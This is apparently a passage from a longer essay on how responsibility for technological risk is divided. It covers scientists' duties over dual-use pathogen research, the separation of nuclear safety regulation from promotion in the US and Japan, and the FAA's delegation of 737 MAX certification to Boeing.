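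Douglas's second objection is that scientists should not be wholly exempt even if the regulators are excellent. He compares an arrangement in which scientists never assess the uses of their work with one in which regulators do nearly all the assessment, but scientists must make at least a cursory one when a clear and severe risk remains despite the regulators' precautions. Such cases are rare, so the second arrangement would add little work, and it might prevent a disaster. It is hard to see how the first could be more efficient.

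Scientists may therefore be able to ignore misuse most of the time. But this exemption is of little use to scientists who face a real dual-use problem, because it does not cover clear and severe risks, and the problem normally arises only when there is such a risk.

Fouchier's manuscript in late 2011 met all the conditions of a dual-use problem. Submitting it would spread new knowledge that could help health authorities recognise a dangerous strain, but might also help someone produce one. The possible harm was a pandemic, so the advisory board, at least, did not find it obvious that full publication was permissible.

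On Douglas's first objection, Fouchier could not assume that somebody else was dealing with the possible misuse of his research. He had a Dutch permit for his laboratory, but it concerned containing the virus and had no bearing on what a reader might do with the paper. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of NIH, had sponsored both studies, but a sponsor's approval of a project is not an independent assessment of the finished paper.

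Even with a good regulator, Fouchier would have needed to make a brief assessment under Douglas's second objection, because the possible harm was so severe. He would have had to ask who might misuse the details, whether they were able to, and whether public health would lose much if only selected laboratories received them. On Douglas's argument, scientists must make this assessment but its result is open, so Fouchier might have concluded that full publication was right. The argument doesn't imply that he gave misuse no thought. It does suggest asking the same questions before the experiment, when he could still have chosen not to create the knowledge.

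By contrast, researchers studying antibodies against tuberculosis could normally leave misuse to others without being careless. The disease is treatable and spreads slowly, and the findings would have no obvious use in a weapon.

### Excuses from a role

The comparison with lawyers has a further weakness, however competent regulators are. *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), by the political philosopher Arthur Applbaum, examines professionals who say that their role permits them to do things that would otherwise be wrong. His most memorable case is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served Louis XVI, then executed him, and later executed members of one defeated faction after another during the French Revolution. Sanson could say that society needed an executioner and that the courts decided who deserved to die. Anyone who finds this defence unsatisfactory should be uneasy when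 a lawyer or an official offers a similar one.

Applbaum argues that a role cannot ordinarily create a moral permission by itself. He is especially critical of professionals who escape an accusation by redescribing what they do. A lawyer who deliberately leads a jury to believe something false may call it advocacy. It may well be advocacy, but it is also deception, even if the profession prefers not to call it that. Similarly, a scientist who says "I am only publishing basic research" may be right and still be giving dangerous people something they need.

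The criticism applies less directly to scientists than to lawyers, because the lawyer personally deceives the jury, while the scientist harms no one unless somebody else chooses to misuse the work. That difference should reduce the blame a scientist deserves, but I do not think it removes the duty to try to prevent future misuse. We would not accept the same excuse from a shopkeeper who sold a knife to a customer who had just threatened to stab someone.

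The professions do not treat a role as a complete exemption from ordinary moral duties. American rules of legal ethics, for instance, allow lawyers to break a client's confidence to prevent a reasonably certain death. If scientists model their division of moral labour on the professions, they can hardly appeal to that model to avoid similar exceptions for severe harm.

### A duty to organise

A scientist who accepts all this may still be powerless alone. Other laboratories continue if one stops, and ministries can ignore a single researcher who asks for better rules. Spruit, Hoople and Rolfe (2015) argue in *Just a Cog in the Machine?* that people who cannot act effectively alone may have a duty to form a group that can.

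Two of the three were doctoral students in engineering at the University of California, Berkeley, and the third was studying ethics in Delft. They were writing about nanotechnology, which more than 100 Berkeley academics in ten departments worked on. No professional body could make decisions for these researchers, and each could truthfully say that they controlled only a small part of what happened.

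The argument starts from a drowning swimmer whom several strangers on a beach could rescue together but not separately. Nobody is in charge of the strangers, but we would blame them if they stood and watched. The philosopher Stephanie Collins turned this intuition into a set of conditions, which Spruit and colleagues adapted for researchers. In simplified form, researchers must take steps to organise if:

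- the problem is morally pressing;
- nobody who has a duty to deal with it is doing so;
- the researchers could form a group able to deal with it;
- they could do this without unreasonable personal or moral cost;
- no other group is likely to form that would have a stronger duty.

Once the group exists, it has the duty to act, and its members have to carry out the tasks it gives them. Each person's duty is modest. A junior researcher only has to help create a group that might prevent pandemics, not prevent them herself.

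The flu researchers met these conditions more easily than the nanotechnologists. Their field was small enough for three people to start a letter and collect signatures from its leading laboratories. The possible harm was also more definite. Spruit and colleagues admit that it is hard to say when an uncertain risk from nanotechnology is pressing enough to oblige anyone to organise, or which of the many people who call their work nanotechnology should do it. They suggest starting with those who have received funding because of that label.

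The pause is also the best answer to the excuse that "someone else will do it anyway". That may be true when researchers act separately, but it stops being true once all the likely competitors have agreed to stop.

But a group of researchers is still a group of enactors. The signatories called their research important both when they announced the pause and when they ended it. They had organised partly to explain its benefits, and nobody outside the field had a vote on when to resume. A professional group can restrain its members, but it can also lobby effectively for them. Spruit and colleagues concede that one cannot know in advance whether a group will reliably do what it was formed to do. The duty to organise is therefore better understood as a duty to help create an independent assessor than as permission for a profession to assess itself.

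### How much can a scientist be expected to foresee?

The best reply to Douglas is that researchers are bad at assessing misuse. Few of them know how criminals or hostile governments behave, and enthusiasm biases their judgement, as the reader who replied to Richard Jones observed. Kawaoka argued in 2013 that the risk already existed in nature and that the danger came from not doing the research. He may have been right, but someone who had spent years on the work would be likely to think so. If every scientist with a risky project makes a cursory assessment and concludes that the project is fine, the assessments will not make anyone safer.

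Another objection is the burden on scientists. Douglas concedes that carefully assessing every experiment and paper would leave them much less time for science. He proposes a specialist agency that they could consult, so that they would only have to predict what their work might reveal and decide whether to trust the agency's advice. Rules of thumb could handle many of the remaining cases. These suggestions answer much of the objection, but they depend on an outside body existing and return most of the labour to it.

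Douglas asks for an assessment only when the risk is clear and severe, but somebody first has to notice that it is. Scientists won't know which of their projects need closer assessment unless they check all of them at least briefly. It may be sensible for scientists to notice and report possible dangers, and for others to decide what to do. Scientists are well placed to notice dangers because they understand an unexpected result before anybody else does, and their enthusiasm for their work matters less if they don't have the final say.

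Current American policy divides the work roughly this way. President Trump ordered a new approach in May 2025, and NIH stopped accepting applications for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. In its *Implementation Update*, NIH also told the researchers it funded to look for such work in their own laboratories. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, came more than fourteen months after the order and replaced the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024.

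It bans federal funding for research that is likely to make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and that could seriously harm society. Before applying for money, the lead scientist must decide whether the project meets or might meet this definition, and confirm the decision in writing. If it might, the scientist and a committee at the institution weigh the risks and benefits and draw up a plan to keep the work out of the prohibited category. A single review body, independent of the researchers, then makes a recommendation to the funding agency. Its members are to include experts in security and ethics, and intelligence agencies can give it information that scientists would not have.

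Each year, the review body may also check up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists said there was nothing to review. This partly addresses the old weakness, since the body might now catch a dangerous project that a funder or researcher overlooked. If an experiment unexpectedly appears to fall into the banned category, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

The government asks more of scientists than Douglas does. He wanted a cursory assessment in rare cases, whereas every applicant in the life sciences must now make a formal one. Applicants must also consider risks that are "biological, physical, technological, informational, epistemic, etc.", a list too broad to give them much guidance. A scientist who fails to recognise and report an unanticipated danger can lose current funding and be barred from federal life-science money for up to five years. Jones's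 complaint about the European nanotechnology code applies more strongly here, because that code carried no penalties. Requiring scientists to look for danger is reasonable, but punishing them for missing something they could not have been expected to see is much harder to justify.

Even supporters of regulation have doubts. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, says in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that ways of implementing the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that shutting down such broad categories of work would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. If researchers cannot tell what the rules forbid,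 cautious ones may abandon useful projects, and careless ones may still sign the form and go ahead.

The policy also does not yet bind institutions that receive no federal money. They are only encouraged to follow it, although a government working group is to consider rules for private research. Someone in Fouchier's position in 2013, with a laboratory abroad and no federal money, could still go ahead if the local authorities agreed.

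Meanwhile, researchers are waiting for the regulators to act. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, counts 40 projects that have been on hold since 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that flagged projects stay paused until the review body exists and the agency has issued its own guidance, which was due within 120 days, by 17 November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, was still advising institutions to watch for the guidance.

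## Nuclear power: separating promotion from control

The NIH funded risky flu research and also judged whether it needed outside review. The United States had already abandoned a similar arrangement for nuclear power. From 1954 until early 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) promoted civilian reactors and decided whether they were safe enough to build, which made it both an enactor and a selector.

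Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, mainly to run the nuclear weapons programme. In 1954 it opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the AEC the added jobs of encouraging the new industry and protecting the public from radiation. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, argue that the AEC's functions proved incompatible within one agency. Both historians worked for the agency that later took over safety regulation, which gave them some reason to favour this conclusion, but they document the conflict in detail.

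Politicians wanted reactors built quickly, more because they feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would get ahead than because the country needed electricity. Private utilities were more hesitant, since reactors were expensive and an accident could ruin them. The AEC therefore had to persuade companies to build reactors while deciding how strict the safety requirements should be. One commissioner, Willard Libby, worried in 1955 that "this great benefit to mankind will be killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

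The best defence of the arrangement is that promoters of nuclear power also wanted it to be safe, because one bad accident could set the industry back by years. The AEC's staff did write careful rules, and the agency never claimed that accidents were impossible. But its officials more readily assumed that somebody would solve the safety problems than that somebody would build the reactors.

### The reactor near Detroit

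In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Engineers had much less experience with breeders than with water-cooled reactors. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, told the AEC privately that there was "insufficient information" to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. It recommended more experiments.

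That June, while the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, was asking Congress for money, a congressman suggested that the utilities never meant to build the reactor. Although the AEC had not yet decided whether to give them a permit, Strauss replied that they would break ground on 8 August and that he intended to attend the ceremony.

The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, revealed the advisers' doubts. The congressional committee that oversaw the AEC asked for their report, but the AEC would hand it over only if the committee kept it confidential. The AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy on any terms.

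The AEC's staff were more optimistic than the advisers because the utilities had promised to carry out tests. On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one for a "conditional" permit, with Murray against. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but he said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

The programme was the AEC's own scheme for getting companies to build demonstration reactors, and this was the first application under it. An agency that only regulated might also have gambled on the tests, but it could hardly have given that reason. The AEC could still refuse the second licence that the utilities needed to run the reactor, but it had made refusing harder, because by then they would have spent years and a great deal of money.

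The reactor, Fermi 1, ran at low power for several years. After it reached full power, a fault in its sodium cooling system melted two of its 103 fuel assemblies, but no radiation escaped. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a report from a group that promotes energy innovation, says that the incident did not seriously test the reactor's layers of protection. That is reassuring about the design, but it does not vindicate the permit, because the advisers had said only that nobody knew enough to rule out a disaster.

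Members of the congressional committee were furious, although many of them had been pressing the AEC to get reactors built faster. The committee's staff considered splitting the agency but advised against it, mainly because it would be hard to recruit good people for purely regulatory work. Instead, in 1957 Congress gave the advisory committee a legal basis, made its reports on licence applications public and required hearings on every reactor. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because they were attached to an accident insurance bill that it badly wanted for the industry.

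### How the AEC came apart

Orders for reactors boomed in the later 1960s. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 per cent, but its regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent. The new reactors were also much bigger, and engineers realised that the building around a large reactor might not contain a melted core. Safety now depended heavily on the emergency system that would flood an overheating core with water.

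The AEC planned a test reactor to study such accidents but diverted money from it to breeder reactors. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on a simulated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real one. About 90 per cent of the emergency water ran through the break in the system without reaching the core.

The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the tests did not prove that the emergency systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the congressional committee, while it rushed to issue interim rules. Utilities were demanding faster licensing at the time, and the chairman was trying to win President Nixon's support for the breeder. Walker and Wellock do not think the regulatory staff ignored the problem, but outsiders could no longer tell whether the AEC's reassurances were engineering judgments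 or promotion.

Critics compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. The industry, meanwhile, complained that licensing took too long, and after the oil embargo of 1973 Nixon asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing. The split therefore had support both from people who wanted more regulation and from people who wanted faster licensing.

President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. It divided the AEC into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a research and development agency that later became part of the Department of Energy (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). Both began work on 19 January 1975. In the Act (*Public Law 93-438*, 1974), the U.S. Congress also called for the regulators to have adequate technical resources after the separation. Worry that they would lack these had stopped an earlier split.

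Walker and Wellock argue that the NRC's safety judgments were harder to override because it made the final decision. But the NRC inherited much of the AEC's work and many of its habits. In March 1979 a stuck valve and a series of operator errors caused about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to melt. The commission that President Carter appointed to investigate found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy in key offices below the top" of the NRC.

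Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but nobody had put the information together. After the accident the NRC set up an office to do that and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. It issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. The 1975 separation had given the NRC the authority to do all this, but the NRC didn't use it fully until the accident forced it to.

### Japan before and after Fukushima

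Japan kept promotion and control together for much longer. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power supply at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up an independent commission of ten people, including a seismologist, two doctors and a journalist. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *a manmade accident*, the commission held 900 hours of hearings and described the relationship between the regulator, NISA, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, as *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Scientific American's *Fukushima Disaster Blame Belongs with Top Leaders at Utilities, Government and Regulators* reports the commission's view that the disaster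 could and should have been avoided.

The commission found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all its power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about the risk, but gave no specific order to address it. In 1956 the AEC had at least weighed its advisers' doubts against its own programme and made a decision, whereas NISA left the decision to the company.

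The passage quoted in beSpacific's *Report* calls the accident "manmade" and blames collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It traces the root causes to "organizational and regulatory systems" rather than to the competence of particular individuals. In Rip's terms, this is a judgment of second-order ethics. NISA's staff spent their careers in a ministry that wanted reactors running, and an official who ordered expensive work at a plant might later move to a job promoting nuclear power.

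In September 2012 Japan abolished NISA and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with the Diet's consent, and the law generally bars its staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. Standards from 2013 require operators to prepare for larger tsunamis and for a total loss of power. They apply to old reactors as well as new ones. Japan had previously left many precautions against severe accidents to the operators.

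In November 2024 the new authority showed that it could block a restart when it rejected Tsuruga 2 because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. But the Diet can take away the authority's powers. In 2023 it moved control over how long reactors may operate to a law that the economy ministry administers, although the authority still checks whether ageing reactors are safe.

### The case against pure control

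A regulator that answers for only one kind of harm has good reason to be too cautious. An NRC official who approves a reactor that melts down can expect an inquiry, but not one whose delays prevent a reactor from being built, even if the utility builds a coal plant instead and its smoke kills people. The NRC does not regulate coal plants, so those deaths never count against it.

President Trump made this complaint in Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, accusing the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" by guarding against "the most remote risks" while ignoring the dangers of other energy sources. Phillip Bond had similarly argued that halting nanotechnology would be unethical, but the benefits he cited hardly existed yet. Reactors have produced electricity for decades, and Longstreth and colleagues cite data on accidents and air pollution showing that nuclear power is far safer than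 coal.

It is harder to show that separating control from promotion caused the delays, because licensing had already slowed down under the AEC. The average wait for a construction permit was about a year in the mid-1960s. By 1970 it was over 18 months by Walker and Wellock's figures and 37 months by those of Longstreth and colleagues. The separation therefore may not explain why, at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the first reactor took six years to go from construction permit to operating licence and the second, which got its permit in 1974, took thirteen. Utilities also placed their last orders of that era in 1978, before Three Mile Island, and cheap natural gas later helped to end a revival in the 2000s.

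The NRC has not always been cautious either. In a study that utilities commissioned in 1994, 41 per cent of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution from the NRC for not going along with its requests. Three years later, government auditors complained that the NRC tolerated declining performance at some plants. Longstreth and colleagues write that the NRC appeared to Congress "both captured and capricious".

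Supporters of a pure controller also argue that somebody else can weigh the benefits. Congress can decide how much risk is acceptable in return for electricity, the Department of Energy can argue for more reactors, and the NRC can check whether each one meets the standard. This works only if Congress revisits the standard when it proves too strict or too lax. Otherwise the regulator makes the trade-off itself without admitting it.

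### Asking the regulator to count the benefits

In 2024, large majorities of both parties in Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which cut fees for developers of advanced reactors and told the NRC to rewrite its mission so as not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. Since January 2025 the NRC's mission has been to protect the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. The new wording restores a little of the promotional role that Congress gave the AEC in 1954, though it doesn't permit unsafe reactors.

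Trump's order went much further, calling for a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules within 18 months, fixed deadlines for licensing, and staff cuts outside reactor licensing. Trump also fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson. In July 2026 the agency published a 553-page proposal. Patel (2026) described it in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* as perhaps the agency's most consequential licensing overhaul in a generation.

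Another proposal would change the rules on radiation exposure. The law sets maximum doses, but plants and hospitals must also keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" below those limits. McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety practice* (2026) reports that the NRC wants to replace this second requirement with a list of actions that depend on the dose. Critics of the old rule say that reducing tiny doses further costs more than any harm it prevents. The NRC has said that it is generally impossible to tell whether very low doses cause any disease, but its proposal keeps the model in which every dose carries some risk. The argument is therefore about whether reducing the remaining risk is worth the cost.

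In September, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the congressional panels that fund the NRC, sent it a letter (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They supported efficient regulation but doubted that anyone had assessed the combined effect of 27 simultaneous rulemakings. They asked for any written dissents by NRC staff and a list of inspections and reviews that the agency had postponed to make time for rewriting its rules. They also asked what evidence would persuade the NRC to restore a rule it had dropped.

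The first major reactor rule under the order became final in October. It lets companies that have tested a reactor with the Department of Energy or the military use the results when they apply for a commercial licence. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) notes that they must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design or site that could affect safety. A week later, Newsroom America reported a rule meant to settle most contested licensing hearings in about a year and the simplest in about six months.

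In November the NRC changed the role of the advisory committee that had objected to the breeder in 1956. The committee will now concentrate on significant safety issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technology (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). Longstreth and colleagues favour this because reviewing familiar designs takes time the experts could spend on new ones. Democrats had objected in July to a bill limiting the committee's reviews (Patteson, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*, 2026).

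Fermi 1 would presumably still go before the committee, since it was novel. The danger the committee spotted in the 1960s, that a melted core might break out of its containment building, is a harder case because it arose in larger versions of a familiar type of reactor. The new rule covers emerging safety issues, but somebody has to recognise an issue as emerging before the committee can look at it.

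Licensing has become faster. The NRC finished its technical review of TerraPower's new reactor in Wyoming in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule. Some of the improvement began before Trump's order. We cannot yet judge the effect on safety, because serious accidents are so rare that a weaker system could run for years without one.

### What independence depends on

Separation means that the people who make the final decisions on safety have no reactor programme of their own to protect. They still need to know as much as the developers do, and the 1950s worry about recruitment remains. Longstreth and colleagues expect the NRC to need more staff if applications rise as forecast. Under the October rule, the NRC saves effort by using evidence from government departments that are trying to get reactors built, so it needs engineers who can tell when that evidence does not apply.

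People also move between the two sides. Rita Baranwal, who once ran the Department of Energy's nuclear office and now works for a reactor company, said in 2026 that dealing with the NRC "feels like a partnership", then apologised because she was unsure whether she was allowed to use the word. Good communication can expose problems earlier, and an engineer who has built reactors may be better at finding faults in them. But TEPCO and NISA also had a good relationship, and a regulator who hopes to work for a developer may not want to antagonise one.

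A separate agency also depends on politicians for its money and its leaders. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it changed how it regulated. Two years later the agency introduced a system that grades problems by their importance to safety, which pleased both the industry and a former safety director at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of nuclear power. Political pressure can therefore improve a regulator, but Domenici's threat would have been just as effective in forcing a bad change.

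The pressure is now more direct. The White House reviews the NRC's rules before the agency proposes them, and the agency can no longer publish early drafts for comment. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator who supports nuclear power, worries that Hanson's firing will undermine public confidence in it. In Acharya's *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* (2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defends the agency's autonomy but also argues that electricity demand requires faster licensing.

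Longstreth and colleagues want faster licensing too, but they think a visibly independent regulator is in the industry's own interest. Many of the new reactor companies are start-ups. A start-up that will go bankrupt without a successful demonstration has a reason to take risks that an established utility would avoid. Even a minor accident at such a company could turn the public against all the others.

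## Boeing 737 MAX: a regulator that delegated to the manufacturer

A regulator with no programme of its own to protect can still delegate assessment to industry. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft in the United States but does not build them. By November 2016, four months before it approved the Boeing 737 MAX, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification tasks to Boeing. Two 737 MAXs crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

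### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA has to approve the design of every American airliner, and then each aircraft built to it. The manufacturer must show that it has met the safety rules, and the FAA must determine whether it has. The law lets the FAA delegate much of its work to qualified people outside the agency, including the manufacturer's employees.

Under the current system, which the FAA created in 2005, a company can hold the authorisation itself and run a unit of employees who approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts on the government's behalf. Boeing received its authorisation in 2009. According to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, completed in February 2024, Boeing's unit had more than 1,000 members. When Boeing was developing the MAX, the FAA called members of the unit authorised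 representatives.

Boeing, an enactor, pays the representatives, who act as selectors when they perform a delegated task. In that role they are legally distinct from the company and must act independently of it. The same engineer may advise colleagues on how to show that a part complies with the rules, and later decide on the FAA's behalf whether they have shown it.

The FAA delegates partly because it has too few staff to check everything, and partly because the manufacturer's engineers know the product best. Aviation authorities in other countries do the same. The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk items and keep the new or safety-critical ones for itself. In practice, four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018.

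This is a reasonable way to divide the work if the FAA can identify which items are new and critical. For the MAX, the FAA depended on Boeing to identify them.

### The software that Boeing played down

The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. Its language is often angry, but the most damaging details come from Boeing's own emails and records.

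The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position on the wing, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

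Boeing assumed that pilots would cope if MCAS came on by mistake. Federal guidance assumes that a pilot will react to such a fault within four seconds. In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives knew about it. The committee found no evidence that anybody told the FAA. Boeing replied that it had not been required to share the documents.

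Boeing also had a financial reason to make MCAS seem unimportant. It wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training. If the FAA required that training, Boeing would owe Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft, and Southwest had firm orders for 200. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it as an addition to an existing system, and an authorised representative agreed.

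The FAA decided what to delegate partly by how new and how critical each item was, so the way an item was described could affect whether the FAA delegated it. Boeing also did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny. The FAA delegated 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 and later delegated nearly all of them, including some that the committee and other investigators thought it should have kept.

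In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated its approval of the redesign with its request to the FAA. Boeing also failed to reassess what would happen if the redesigned system malfunctioned.

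Some of the authorised representatives saw the danger. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight on which MCAS had worked against the pilot, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings. Colleagues at Boeing discounted these concerns, and the representative did not report them to the FAA.

On 29 October 2018 a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave false readings after take-off from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same problem had occurred on the aircraft the day before, when an extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain did not mention cutting the power in the maintenance log. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off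 in much the same way, killing 157. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

Although some people blamed the airlines, Boeing had designed a system that relied on pilots to correct its errors quickly, and then left the system out of their manual. Lion Air did have a poor safety record, and a better log entry might have saved flight 610.

### Between the manager and the regulator

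Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives in 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification. Of the respondents, 39 per cent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A year earlier, Boeing had agreed to pay $12 million to settle a series of FAA enforcement cases. The settlement required the two most senior people in the unit to stop advocating for Boeing, which the rules on independence should already have ensured.

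A representative who went to the FAA could not count on its support. FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own experts, for example over lightning protection on the 787. In a draft February 2020 survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49 per cent of respondents thought safety concerns would not be addressed, and 54 per cent of those in the service that certifies aircraft thought the agency delegated inappropriately. The House committee called the FAA's relationship with Boeing regulatory capture, a term the Fukushima commission had also used in Japan.

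The Department of Transportation's inspector general, whose office audits the FAA, was more restrained in a February 2021 report. It found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's unit was not set up to make its members "adequately independent". The office made 14 recommendations, two of which were still listed as open in June 2026. One of the two was to update the rule on adding new technology to old aircraft models, as Boeing had done with MCAS.

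Everyone had followed the process, which is hardly reassuring and makes it difficult to blame individuals. The House committee accepted that the representatives broke no rule in some of the cases where they stayed silent. They knew about the ten-second test but had no clear duty to report it, and the FAA, which had to judge the aircraft, did not know about it. The MAX's chief project engineer approved the 2016 redesign without knowing that MCAS used one sensor or could activate repeatedly. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, and that "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me". Beck's phrase "organised irresponsibility" fits this well. It is easier to blame Boeing as a company, because its staff collectively had all the information.

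Even after the crashes, while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, Boeing inappropriately influenced the agency's simulator tests, according to investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee, who worked under a Republican chairman. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

### Reform, and a missing panel

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law kept delegation but added safeguards. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA has to approve new members of a manufacturer's unit, and supervisors who interfere with them can face civil penalties. The law also required the FAA to pay more attention to how pilots actually behave, and to make manufacturers adopt safety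 management systems with a code of ethics that makes safety the highest priority.

The law did not change Boeing's culture at once. In 2021 the acting head of the FAA office that oversees Boeing wrote that the company's culture appeared to make it hard for unit members to speak openly to the agency. He thought Boeing's influence over their appointment and management left "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence" (Stars and Stripes, 2021).

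Boeing then separated the administration of the unit from the company's design engineers and business divisions, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to advise members who had concerns. The expert panel required by the 2020 law reviewed these changes through more than 250 interviews and 4,000 pages of company documents. It concluded that the changes had reduced opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, because the company could still punish people through their pay or furlough ranking. Some engineers had hardly met their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones.

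The expert panel also looked at Boeing executives' annual bonuses, of which product safety accounted for about 4 per cent for 2022. In August 2023 the company changed a line in its safety policy from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation". The wording may not matter much, but many employees doubted that the safety programme would last.

In January 2024, as the panel was finishing its work, the cover over an unused exit blew off a new Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in mid-air. Nobody died. Accident investigators found that the bolts meant to hold the cover in place were missing when the aircraft left Boeing's factory. The FAA responded by limiting MAX production to 38 aircraft a month.

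This was a failure in manufacturing, not design, and delegation does not explain it. The FAA had withdrawn Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019, so the agency had made the final check on this one itself. An inspector looking at a finished aircraft may be unable to tell that somebody left out bolts behind a wall panel weeks earlier.

The FAA has since returned that authority to Boeing, along with authority to issue certificates for the 787, which it had taken over in 2022 because of production problems. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for both models in alternate weeks. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) reported on 17 July that the FAA had found production quality was similar whichever of them did the checking, and that Boeing would issue all the certificates from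 the following week. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) adds that the FAA expects its inspectors to spend more time looking for defects earlier in production. The limit on MAX production had risen to 47 a month by that summer.

Alternating the checks was a sensible test, and few regulators have such direct evidence about delegation. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing results, and two sets of inspectors can agree while both miss the same fault. The test also concerned finished aircraft, so it provides no evidence about whether Boeing's employees would now challenge a doubtful assumption in a new design.

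### The case for delegation

The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years, during which flying became very safe. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines flew more than ten million flights a year, and one passenger died in an accident in that whole period. Dan Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, cited this record to foreign regulators in May 2019, two months after the second MAX crash.

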